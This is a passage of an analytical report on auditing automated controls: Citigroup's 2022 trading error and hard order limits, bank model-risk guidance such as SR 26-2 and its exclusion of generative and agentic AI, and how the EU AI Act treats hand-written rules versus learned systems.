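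Banks could also let outsiders do this without publishing how their systems work. Computable reports that a judge in The Hague allowed bunq to withhold details of its monitoring from a customer whose payment had triggered it, because the details could help people get around the system. The association accepts that supervisors need much more than customers do, including technical documentation and explanations of individual alerts.

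In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging US banks' programmes by their effectiveness and encouraging machine learning, which would make such evidence more important in the United States. DNB took a similar approach in the second bunq case, but its decision to fine one bank over four files ran to 74 pages, and its answer to the objection ran to another 93. Examiners can't assess every bank in that much detail, and they may be tempted to rely on simple counts such as the number of reports filed, which a bank can raise by reporting more innocent customers. They would learn more by asking each bank, whether it uses rules, a model or both, to take a random sample of the customers it did not flag and investigate them as thoroughly as those it flagged.

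## Citigroup's 2022 trading error: order limits required by law

Dutch law lets a bank choose how it monitors its customers, but the law on electronic share trading requires written rules. In the United States, the EU and the UK, a firm that trades electronically must set limits in advance, and its software must reject any order that exceeds them before the order reaches a market. Citigroup had several such limits in London on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders tried to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created orders worth $444 billion.

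### What the law requires

Many brokers let customers trade on exchanges under the broker's name. Before 2010, some let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, a practice called "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ended this with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Under the rule, a broker's software has to reject any order that would take a customer over a pre-set credit limit or the broker over a capital limit. It also has to reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker has to control these checks itself so that customers aren't responsible for checking their own orders.

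The first major case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a US broker. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software flooded the market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Mondaq reports that Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. Brokers had been required to comply since July 2011, but evidently not all of them had working limits a year later.

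In the EU, the MiFID II directive and a more detailed regulation under it impose similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. The rules cover any trading in which a computer decides some feature of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The UK has equivalent rules.

| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside set limits | Limits on price, value and number of shares |
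| Credit | A limit for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
| Runaway software | Reject duplicate orders | Limit the number of messages sent to the market |
| Stopping everything | No separate requirement | A "kill" function that cancels all unexecuted orders at once |
| Yearly check | A review, and a certificate from the chief executive | A self-assessment and a validation report |

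None of these rules sets the limits themselves. The SEC thought that no single model would suit every broker, and European firms also choose their own limits according to what they trade and how much risk they accept. The law requires firms to have reasonable limits, and a firm and its regulator can disagree about what is reasonable.

A hard block is a limit that the trader can't override, while a soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. The briefing came out almost four years after Citigroup's error.

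### Why regulators chose fixed limits

The SEC was worried about how quickly a faulty program can send orders. It gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person can't check orders at that rate, so the check has to be automatic and happen before each order is sent.

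The check should be a fixed limit because the danger is visible in the order itself. A broker knows how much it can afford to lose, so it doesn't need thousands of past examples to recognise an order that would cost more. Huge mistaken orders are also rare, so there would be little to train a classifier on. Speed alone doesn't justify a fixed limit, because a learned classifier can also be automatic.

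Some brokers wanted more flexibility because their customers place many orders and expect only a few to execute. The SEC allowed them to count open orders at a discount, using a risk model that predicts how many will execute, as long as they keep checking the model's accuracy. If a customer has a credit limit of $1 million and $5 million in open orders, and the model predicts that 10% will execute, the broker counts $500,000 and lets the customer keep trading. If prices then move sharply and every order executes, the customer ends up at five times the limit. The limit is still easy to read, but it now applies to predicted exposure, so it no longer guarantees much about actual exposure.

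Brokers may check for fraud and market manipulation after the trade instead of applying fixed limits before it, and the SEC does not require them to check immediately. A manipulative order can look exactly like an honest one, so telling them apart may require knowing what else the trader did that day and why.

### The morning of 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's London broker. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises whether they are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the error almost minute by minute.

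A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares as a first step in hedging the deal. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

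The trader then checked a field that should have revealed the mistake. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field read −58,000,000, so it looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The warning for the whole basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful. But it also depended on the missing price data, so it showed only that the basket's value could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading them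 all. A second pop-up gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began selling the shares, in slices meant to last the rest of the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. The Citigroup desk that was supposed to monitor these orders was covering for colleagues on leave. It called other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders from its own firm. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

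The trader was the first to notice the error, when a risk screen at 09:07 showed a position of minus $800 million, growing quickly, instead of the expected plus $1.075 billion. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The second monitoring team emailed its concerns twenty minutes later. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

### Where the $444 billion went

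The FCA's notice makes it possible to follow the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to CitiSmart, the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
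| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Accounts of the case give different figures because the figures refer to different stages. Both notices state that orders worth $196 billion went to the CitiSmart algorithm. The FCA's press release gives $189 billion, which leaves out seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept, and reports that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, puts the blocked share at 95%, which seems to include the $163 billion suspended after selling began.

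CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not because of their size, so the fairest figure for what the hard blocks stopped is $248 billion, or 56% of the basket. The orders that passed the hard blocks were still worth about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

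### The missing limit

The order system's hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none applied to the basket as a whole. Both regulators found that such a block would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on whole baskets since 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. London added the same limit eleven days after the error.

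The regulators didn't need a sample or a confidence interval to reach this finding, because $444 billion is more than $4 billion. An auditor with the list of limits could also have found the gap before anyone made a mistake. With a limit of $2 billion per stock, a basket of 349 stocks could be worth up to $698 billion and still pass, as long as no single order exceeded 200 million shares. The auditor could then have asked Citigroup whether it ever expected to sell that much at once.

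The finding depends on how Citigroup would have programmed the limit. The basket's value was not available to the soft limit that morning, so a hard limit using the same data would have needed an instruction to reject any basket it could not value. A mathematical proof that the limit holds for every order would also have to cover baskets that cannot be valued.

Citigroup already had a second hard block for orders that went to markets without passing through CitiSmart's algorithms. It stopped any order larger than 95% of the stock's normal daily trading volume. The regulators found that the same limit would have stopped every order in the basket.

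The regulators were less exact about the effect of a third control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, and the Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that at 5% the sales would have been significantly smaller. Neither regulator estimates how much smaller, which would require working out how far each price would have fallen if Citigroup had stopped selling earlier. This rule is as readable as the others, but nobody can calculate its effect from the order alone, because the effect depends on how the market reacts.

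If Citigroup had relied on a learned classifier, the regulators could have run the basket through a saved copy to see whether it raised an alarm. They would have found it much harder to determine the largest basket the classifier would ever allow, or how to fix the classifier. They might well have told Citigroup to add a fixed limit as a backup.

EU rules already have this effect on firms that trade with learned models. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human involvement. It expects firms to consider the risks of these signals when they design their limits. But a $4 billion limit works the same way whether a person or a neural network chose the trade, and an auditor can check it without understanding either. Some developers put similar limits on the actions of AI agents.

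### Why orders are an easy case

A limit works well for trading orders because the harm an order can do depends mostly on its size. An order for $444 billion is dangerous whatever the reason for it, and almost no legitimate order is nearly that large. TD Bank could not have written a comparable limit for money laundering, because many large transfers are legitimate and many laundering transfers are small.

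Firms also find out when their limits fail to stop a mistaken order, usually on the same day, because the order leaves them with a position they didn't want, often at a loss. That gives them the evidence and the motive to fix the limits. By contrast, a bank may never learn that it missed a money launderer, and may earn fees from the account in the meantime.

The trader had made a mistake and would presumably have welcomed a block. Someone trying to evade a $4 billion limit could divide $444 billion into 112 smaller baskets. ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from splitting up blocked orders, and to apply their limits both to the original order and to the pieces that software cuts it into. This is easy when software splits the order, because it can track which pieces belong together. When a person enters the pieces separately, the firm has to work out whether they are connected, as a bank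 does when it sees three deposits of $9,000. The FCA thinks a hard limit on baskets would also reduce the risk of deliberate abuse. This is plausible because the limit caps how much a trader can submit at once, but the Citigroup case provides no evidence either way.

A hard block can miss even an honest mistake if the order is below the limit. The $4 billion limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order 50 times too large would stay below it. A much lower limit would stop more mistakes but also more genuine trades. To catch errors below the hard limit, a firm relies on its other limits and on traders reading the warnings.

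### Limits that were loose, ignored or switched off

After an earlier error in November 2020, a Citigroup trader said that the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through it. Such low precision affects written rules as much as classifiers. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

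ESMA now recommends that traders be required to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. That would probably help, although a trader who has typed 58 million into the wrong box may repeat the mistake when re-entering the order.

The hard limits had problems too. The limit of $2 billion for each stock let $196 billion through, which suggests that it was too high. After the error, Citigroup cut it to $250 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats the size of this cut as a sign that the old limit was too high, but this is weak evidence, since a firm that has just caused a crash may cut its limits further than it needs to. Citigroup had a sensible reason to loosen the 15% threshold during the turmoil of early 2020, but then nobody reviewed it for two years.

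Other order controls at Citigroup were weaker than they appeared. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum order value in a price-quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that Citigroup's own policy required. In January 2021, staff switched off a redundant check in another system, and a software bug switched off the check for duplicate orders as well. Because the disabled check could not raise alerts, nobody at Citigroup noticed until May, when the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange spotted the problem, and the system had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it.

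An auditor who read only Citigroup's list of controls would have missed some of this. An outside review in 2022 found that the list gave the wrong threshold for one control and left out some of the order system's controls. Citigroup also tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them.

Citigroup was probably not unusual in having gaps. In response to the crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed trading firms' limits and found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust (ESMA, 2024). ESMA's later briefing on the review includes no figures for how many mistaken orders the limits stop or miss. An auditor can get a partial answer by entering deliberately oversized orders in a test copy of the whole chain, with the price feed switched off in some tests, and checking that none gets through.

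## Bank model-risk guidance: which systems supervisors count as models

A $4 billion limit on baskets of shares doesn't predict anything, so Citigroup can check it without knowing much about markets. Many of a bank's other systems predict things such as how many borrowers will default. Supervisors in several countries have published guidance on how banks should check these systems, which they call models. Most of that guidance doesn't apply to systems that aren't models. In the United States, this now excludes simple written rules and the newest kinds of AI.

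### Model risk and how banks check for it

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. The model may be wrong, or a bank may use a good model for something it was not built to do. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, banks relied before the 2008 financial crisis on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

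On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new document is shorter but keeps the same three parts of validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected.

The first part, conceptual soundness, is about whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind a model isn't always practical, and suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. A bank could compare its classifier with a readable model on the same data, which is close to Rudin's milder proposal.

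Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

If 320 borrowers default, that is more than eight standard deviations above the prediction, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Either 2% was too low or many borrowers defaulted for a shared reason, such as a recession. This check is much harder for money laundering because many cases are never detected.

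The third part is continuing monitoring, because a model that worked last year may fail when the bank's products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also describe "effective challenge", in which a model is criticised by people with the relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed where necessary. TD Bank's compliance staff had the expertise when they proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, but they evidently lacked the standing to get the proposal adopted.

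The old guidance covered reviewers' independence in more detail, including reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). SR 26-2 gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation. It also drops the detailed discussion of verifying computer code, which is a check on conformance, and of analysing overrides, which Citigroup's auditors found was not being done properly.

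### A hand-written rule with a tuned threshold

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method or system that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in a spreadsheet. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software, but only if there are no such theories "underpinning their design or use".

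The earlier rule about $8,000 in cash over five days is outside the guidance if a committee picked $8,000 because it seemed sensible. But the bank's analysts might instead have ranked 200,000 accounts by the most cash each took in over any five days in the past year, and set the threshold to flag the top 0.5%, or 1,000 accounts. If that also gave $8,000, the two rules would work identically, and an auditor reading the code couldn't tell them apart. Yet the exclusion may not cover the second rule, because its design used some statistics.

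The second rule still isn't a model, because a model also has to be complex and produce a quantitative estimate. This rule adds up deposits and returns yes or no. The tuning is more likely to count as a model, especially if the analysts estimated how the chance of finding reportable activity changes with the amount of cash. A bank could also treat its whole monitoring system as one model, since the definition covers systems. This would make sense if the bank uses statistical methods to group customers and tunes dozens of thresholds for each group.

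The most sensible reading is probably that the bank should validate the tuning and only needs to test that the code applies the resulting threshold correctly, but the wording is ambiguous. Orrick's summary excludes deterministic rule-based processes without qualification and attaches the condition about theories only to software, whereas the word "their" in the original suggests that the condition applies to both. The 2021 statement on money-laundering systems partly clarified how to categorise them, but the agencies withdrew it without a replacement.

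The guidance treats other systems at the same bank as follows.

| System | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| $8,000 threshold that a committee chose | Outside |
| $8,000 threshold from statistical tuning | Unclear |
| Short readable list of conditions that an algorithm found in past cases | Unclear, because it has statistics behind it but may not be complex |
| Learned classifier that scores deposits | Inside |
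| Language model that reviews alerts | Outside, because it is generative AI |

The guidance counts a classifier with fixed weights as a model because it was built using statistics, even though it is deterministic. Readability doesn't decide whether a system is a model either.

This is a problem for money-laundering rules, because a threshold set without analysis needs at least as much checking as one set with it. In the tuned example, a reviewer of conceptual soundness would ask why the bank flags 0.5% of accounts. The bank may have chosen that share because its analysts can handle 1,000 alerts, which is not evidence of how many launderers deposit less than $8,000. Outcomes analysis could compare alerts just above the threshold with a sample of accounts just below it. If 4% of each group need a suspicious activity report, the threshold is probably too high. Monitoring would show whether rising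 prices had pushed more honest shops over the threshold. All three checks would work equally well on the $8,000 threshold chosen by the committee, but the bank that did no analysis has a clearer case for skipping them.

A better definition probably would not have helped TD Bank, because the broader 2011 guidance was in force during the years when the bank tested almost none of its thresholds.

### Generative AI and agents

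The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because they consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI here means systems that can take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as produce answers. SR 26-2 still covers other AI that meets the definition of a model.

As a result, two systems that do the same job can be treated differently. The Hong Kong bank mentioned earlier uses a learned model to dismiss low-risk alerts. An American bank doing the same would have a list of checks for the model. If it switched to a language model that reads each alert and closes the harmless ones, SR 26-2 would leave the bank to choose appropriate controls under its general risk management. With either system, the same mistakes would matter, and the bank would have to sample the closed alerts to find them.

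In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). By June examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

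In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", which does not mean that the systems are more capable than people. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, human oversight and independent challenge. The OCC suggests basing a system's risk rating on what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

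That is a better basis for deciding how much scrutiny a safeguard needs than the complexity test in SR 26-2, because a simple rule that releases payments can do a lot of damage if someone gets it wrong. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under its model-risk component, some of the usual principles "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks.

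### The case for the exclusions

If validating one rule took forty hours, the bank with 3,000 monitoring rules would need 120,000 hours, or nearly sixty people working for a year. Much of that time would be wasted on rules that need only a test of the code. For example, a rule that blocks payments to a named person under sanctions has no statistical theory to review.

Orrick reports that supervisors applied the old guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially to community banks. The agencies had expected that guidance to be most relevant to banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and SR 26-2 raises that threshold to more than $30 billion. Smaller banks may still find the new guidance relevant if they use many models or complex ones. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that what works for large institutions with complex AI isn't appropriate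 for smaller ones with simpler uses, according to ICBA's *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026).

Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, argues that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technologies may need another approach. The argument has some merit, because a language model may give different answers to the same question and its developer may update it often. A bank that spends three months validating one version may be using another by the time it finishes.

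American Banker's opinion piece agrees that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it.

### The case against

Rapid change is a reason to test more often, but it does not explain why a bank would need no specific tests. The principles in SR 26-2 are also general enough to fit a language model: a bank should state the model's purpose, test it before use, learn its limits and keep checking it. The OCC borrowed several of these principles for its November framework, which suggests that they were at least partly suitable.

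SR 26-2 sensibly advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share assumptions. That advice applies especially well to agents, which the document excludes. American Banker's opinion piece describes how one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread through the whole process.

State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee also warned that recent policies making it harder for examiners to criticise banks could obstruct oversight of the risks AI creates.

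SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they keep the power to act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its classifier therefore can't object on that ground alone. The examiner must also show that the omission was unsafe, unsound or illegal, which takes more work, as DNB found in the bunq case.

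This also makes it matter less whether the guidance covers a system. A bank that doesn't count a simple rule as a model must still comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, and New York's Part 504 requires end-to-end testing of monitoring either way. The definition probably matters most inside large banks, where it influences which systems the validation team examines. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their AI. The piece also notes that GAO found the 2011 document, which the agencies had called guidance, to be legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

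### Britain and Canada

Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes mathematical theories, does not require a model to be complex, and allows qualitative output, which could include an alert or a paragraph of text. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI.

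SS1/23 divides the checks much as conformance and adequacy do. A bank should test that every quantitative method supporting its decisions is implemented and used correctly. If the method is a model, the bank should also verify that it suits the decision and that its assumptions are valid. The PRA recognises that written rules can need this second kind of check too, because they have become "vastly more complex and statistically orientated". Banks should consider applying the relevant parts of the guidance to rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions. Other rules need sound, documented controls.

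PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks* reports that the PRA kept rule-based methods in the document despite feedback, so some firms evidently disliked their inclusion. KPMG's *Navigating the DQM landscape* (2025) describes firms making significant progress in identifying and validating such methods, though KPMG, as a consultancy, has an interest in the work.

The British approach suits the bank with 3,000 interacting rules. It would help less with a simple but badly set rule like TD Bank's Zelle scenario, because a firm could reasonably decide that such a rule was not complex and check only that the software applied it correctly.

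Canada's Guideline E-23 defines models even more broadly. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The definition explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and covers judgemental assumptions as well as statistical techniques. Under that wording, even the $8,000 threshold that a committee chose could count as a model. The guideline bases the amount of scrutiny on a model's risk, so the bank could still check a minor rule lightly, but it would first have to list the rule and decide how much harm a bad threshold could do.

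## The EU AI Act: duties on learned systems and the exclusion of hand-written rules

American bank supervisors consider a system's complexity, among other things, when they decide whether to treat it as a model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the origin of a system's rules matters more. The Act may impose many duties on a tool that learned its rules from data, but it imposes none on a tool that only applies rules people wrote. This gives developers a reason to write readable rules, although the Act doesn't require them.

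### Where the line falls

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions (amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition doesn't require a system to adapt, so a classifier with fixed weights still counts.

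Whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends mostly on whether it "infers". Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble, says the definition should not cover "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and these often run on rules that people wrote.

In July 2025, the European Commission tried to clarify the Act's definition of an AI system in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. In the Commission's view, the definition excludes software that follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month. It does cover expert systems, which combine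 facts and rules from human experts to reach a conclusion. The Commission's example is early software for medical diagnosis, which encoded doctors' knowledge and applied it to a patient's symptoms.

The difference seems to be that an expert system chains its rules together. It might conclude from two symptoms that an infection is likely, then use that conclusion in another rule that recommends a test. But the Commission treats a chess program that searches many moves ahead as a "classical heuristic" outside the definition, although the program arguably does more reasoning than a simple expert system. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog's comment on an earlier version of the guidelines, found that they had magnified the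 contradictions in Recital 12.

The Act itself now gives firmer evidence than the guidelines that expert systems count as AI, because it is law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lists the types of AI system that notified bodies may apply to assess, and one entry is for symbolic AI, expert systems and knowledge-based systems.

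The line is also unclear for systems that learn. The Commission excludes those whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It also mentions logistic regression in a confusing passage about well-established optimisation methods that fall outside the Act. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability, and lenders have long used it for credit scores. If using it took a system outside the Act, many credit-scoring systems would be exempt, even though the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to the exclusion of simple statistical systems and hopes regulators will use sound reasoning instead.

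### One benefits tool, five designs

Suppose a city's housing-benefit office wants software that flags claims for an investigator to check before payment. A developer could build it in several ways.

| Design | AI system under the Act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write ten conditions, such as rent above 70% of declared income | No | The software only checks conditions that people wrote |
| Staff write 200 rules, and the software chains them into a conclusion about the household | Probably | It is an expert system |
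| A statistician uses past claims to choose the 70% threshold | Unclear | There was modelling at the design stage, but perhaps only of a basic kind |
| An algorithm finds a short, readable list of conditions in 50,000 past claims | Probably | The rules came from data |
| A classifier scores each claim using 300 figures | Yes | It is machine learning |

The Act's heavy duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential benefits, but not banks' monitoring for money laundering, so bunq's models, though AI systems, are probably not high-risk.

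The Act exempts from its high-risk category some systems that do preparatory work or narrow procedural tasks and pose no significant risk. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or reliability. A classifier that scores claimants would almost certainly do that, even if it only prepares a list for investigators.

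So the Act imposes the full set of duties for the classifier and none for the ten written conditions. Data protection and administrative law still apply to the conditions, but the Act would not require anyone to set a pass mark for them, test them against it or keep logs of what they flagged.

### Does the Act reward readable rules?

The European Commission's main argument for regulating AI, given on its *AI Act* page, is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for instance in an application for public benefits. Ten written conditions have much less of this problem. Exempting them gives the benefits office a reason to try them before buying a classifier, and Rudin would presumably welcome any push towards simpler tools.

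The exemption depends on whether people wrote the rules, not on whether anyone can understand them. A readable list of rules that an algorithm found is probably subject to the full duties, while 3,000 hand-written conditions with exceptions might be subject to none. The exemption also doesn't require an office to show its written rules to anyone.

A readable rule can also do great harm. The office might divide each claimant's annual taxable income by twelve and demand repayment from anyone who declared less than that in a month. Suppose a woman earns €4,000 a month from January to June, loses her job, and correctly declares no income from July to December. The rule would count her income as €2,000 in every month and treat half a year of benefits as overpaid. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. This arithmetic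 looks like what the Commission calls basic data processing, so a European version would presumably fall outside the Act.

One advantage of the exclusion is that a judge can find this fault by hand, without an expert in machine learning. But that helps only after somebody has looked at the rule, and TD Bank's readable rules stayed broken for years. It would make more sense to decide which tools need testing by how many people they affect and how badly, as the Act already does in part when it sorts AI systems by risk. Such a law could cover every tax table and payroll spreadsheet, so it would need a high threshold.

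### The duties that matter to an auditor

The duties on a high-risk system fall mainly on its provider, the organisation that develops it or has it developed and puts its name on it. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, for as long as the system is in use. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set beforehand. This helps an auditor because the provider can't legitimately choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

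Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. An expert system has no training data, so the requirement applies only to its test data.

A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For most systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their exact contents. A log of each claim's score would show which claims the classifier flagged, but an auditor would also need the 300 figures behind a score to replay the decision. Logs kept for only six months may also be gone if a claimant complains a year later. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

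Under the transparency duty, the benefits office must be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider has to state the system's accuracy, how it measured that accuracy, and what could reduce it. The provider doesn't have to make the classifier inspectable, and must supply information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". All this information goes to the office and not to claimants, though another article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

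The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Being able to intervene helps little if people use that power badly, as when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings. An auditor could check how often investigators disagree with the classifier, and give them some claims with deliberately wrong scores to see whether they notice.

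Finally, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions. The system must also withstand attacks, including inputs designed to make it fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

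### Backup rules are optional

Article 15 comes closest to requiring written rules alongside a learned system. Under it, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it goes outside "predetermined boundaries". Such a boundary would usually be a rule-based control. But this is only an example, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not make a rule-based layer compulsory. The stop button for human oversight is also a fixed mechanism, but a person has to press it, and the Act requires it only where appropriate and proportionate.

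A provider might still need a written rule to meet its duty to manage risk. For example, tests might show that the classifier gives far too high a score to people who have just left hospital, and retraining might not fix this. The provider could add a rule that stops the software from ever suspending a payment without an investigator's decision. This would limit the harm from those errors and from others that the tests missed. If nothing else made the remaining risk acceptable, the provider would have to add the rule or not sell the tool.

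Electronic trading law requires hard limits in every case, but a benefits claim may have no number that measures the danger as well as order size does in trading. It therefore seems reasonable to require a fixed rule only where someone can show what it would prevent.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment. The assessment procedure depends on the system's purpose, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 43* page and the 2026 amendments.

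| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
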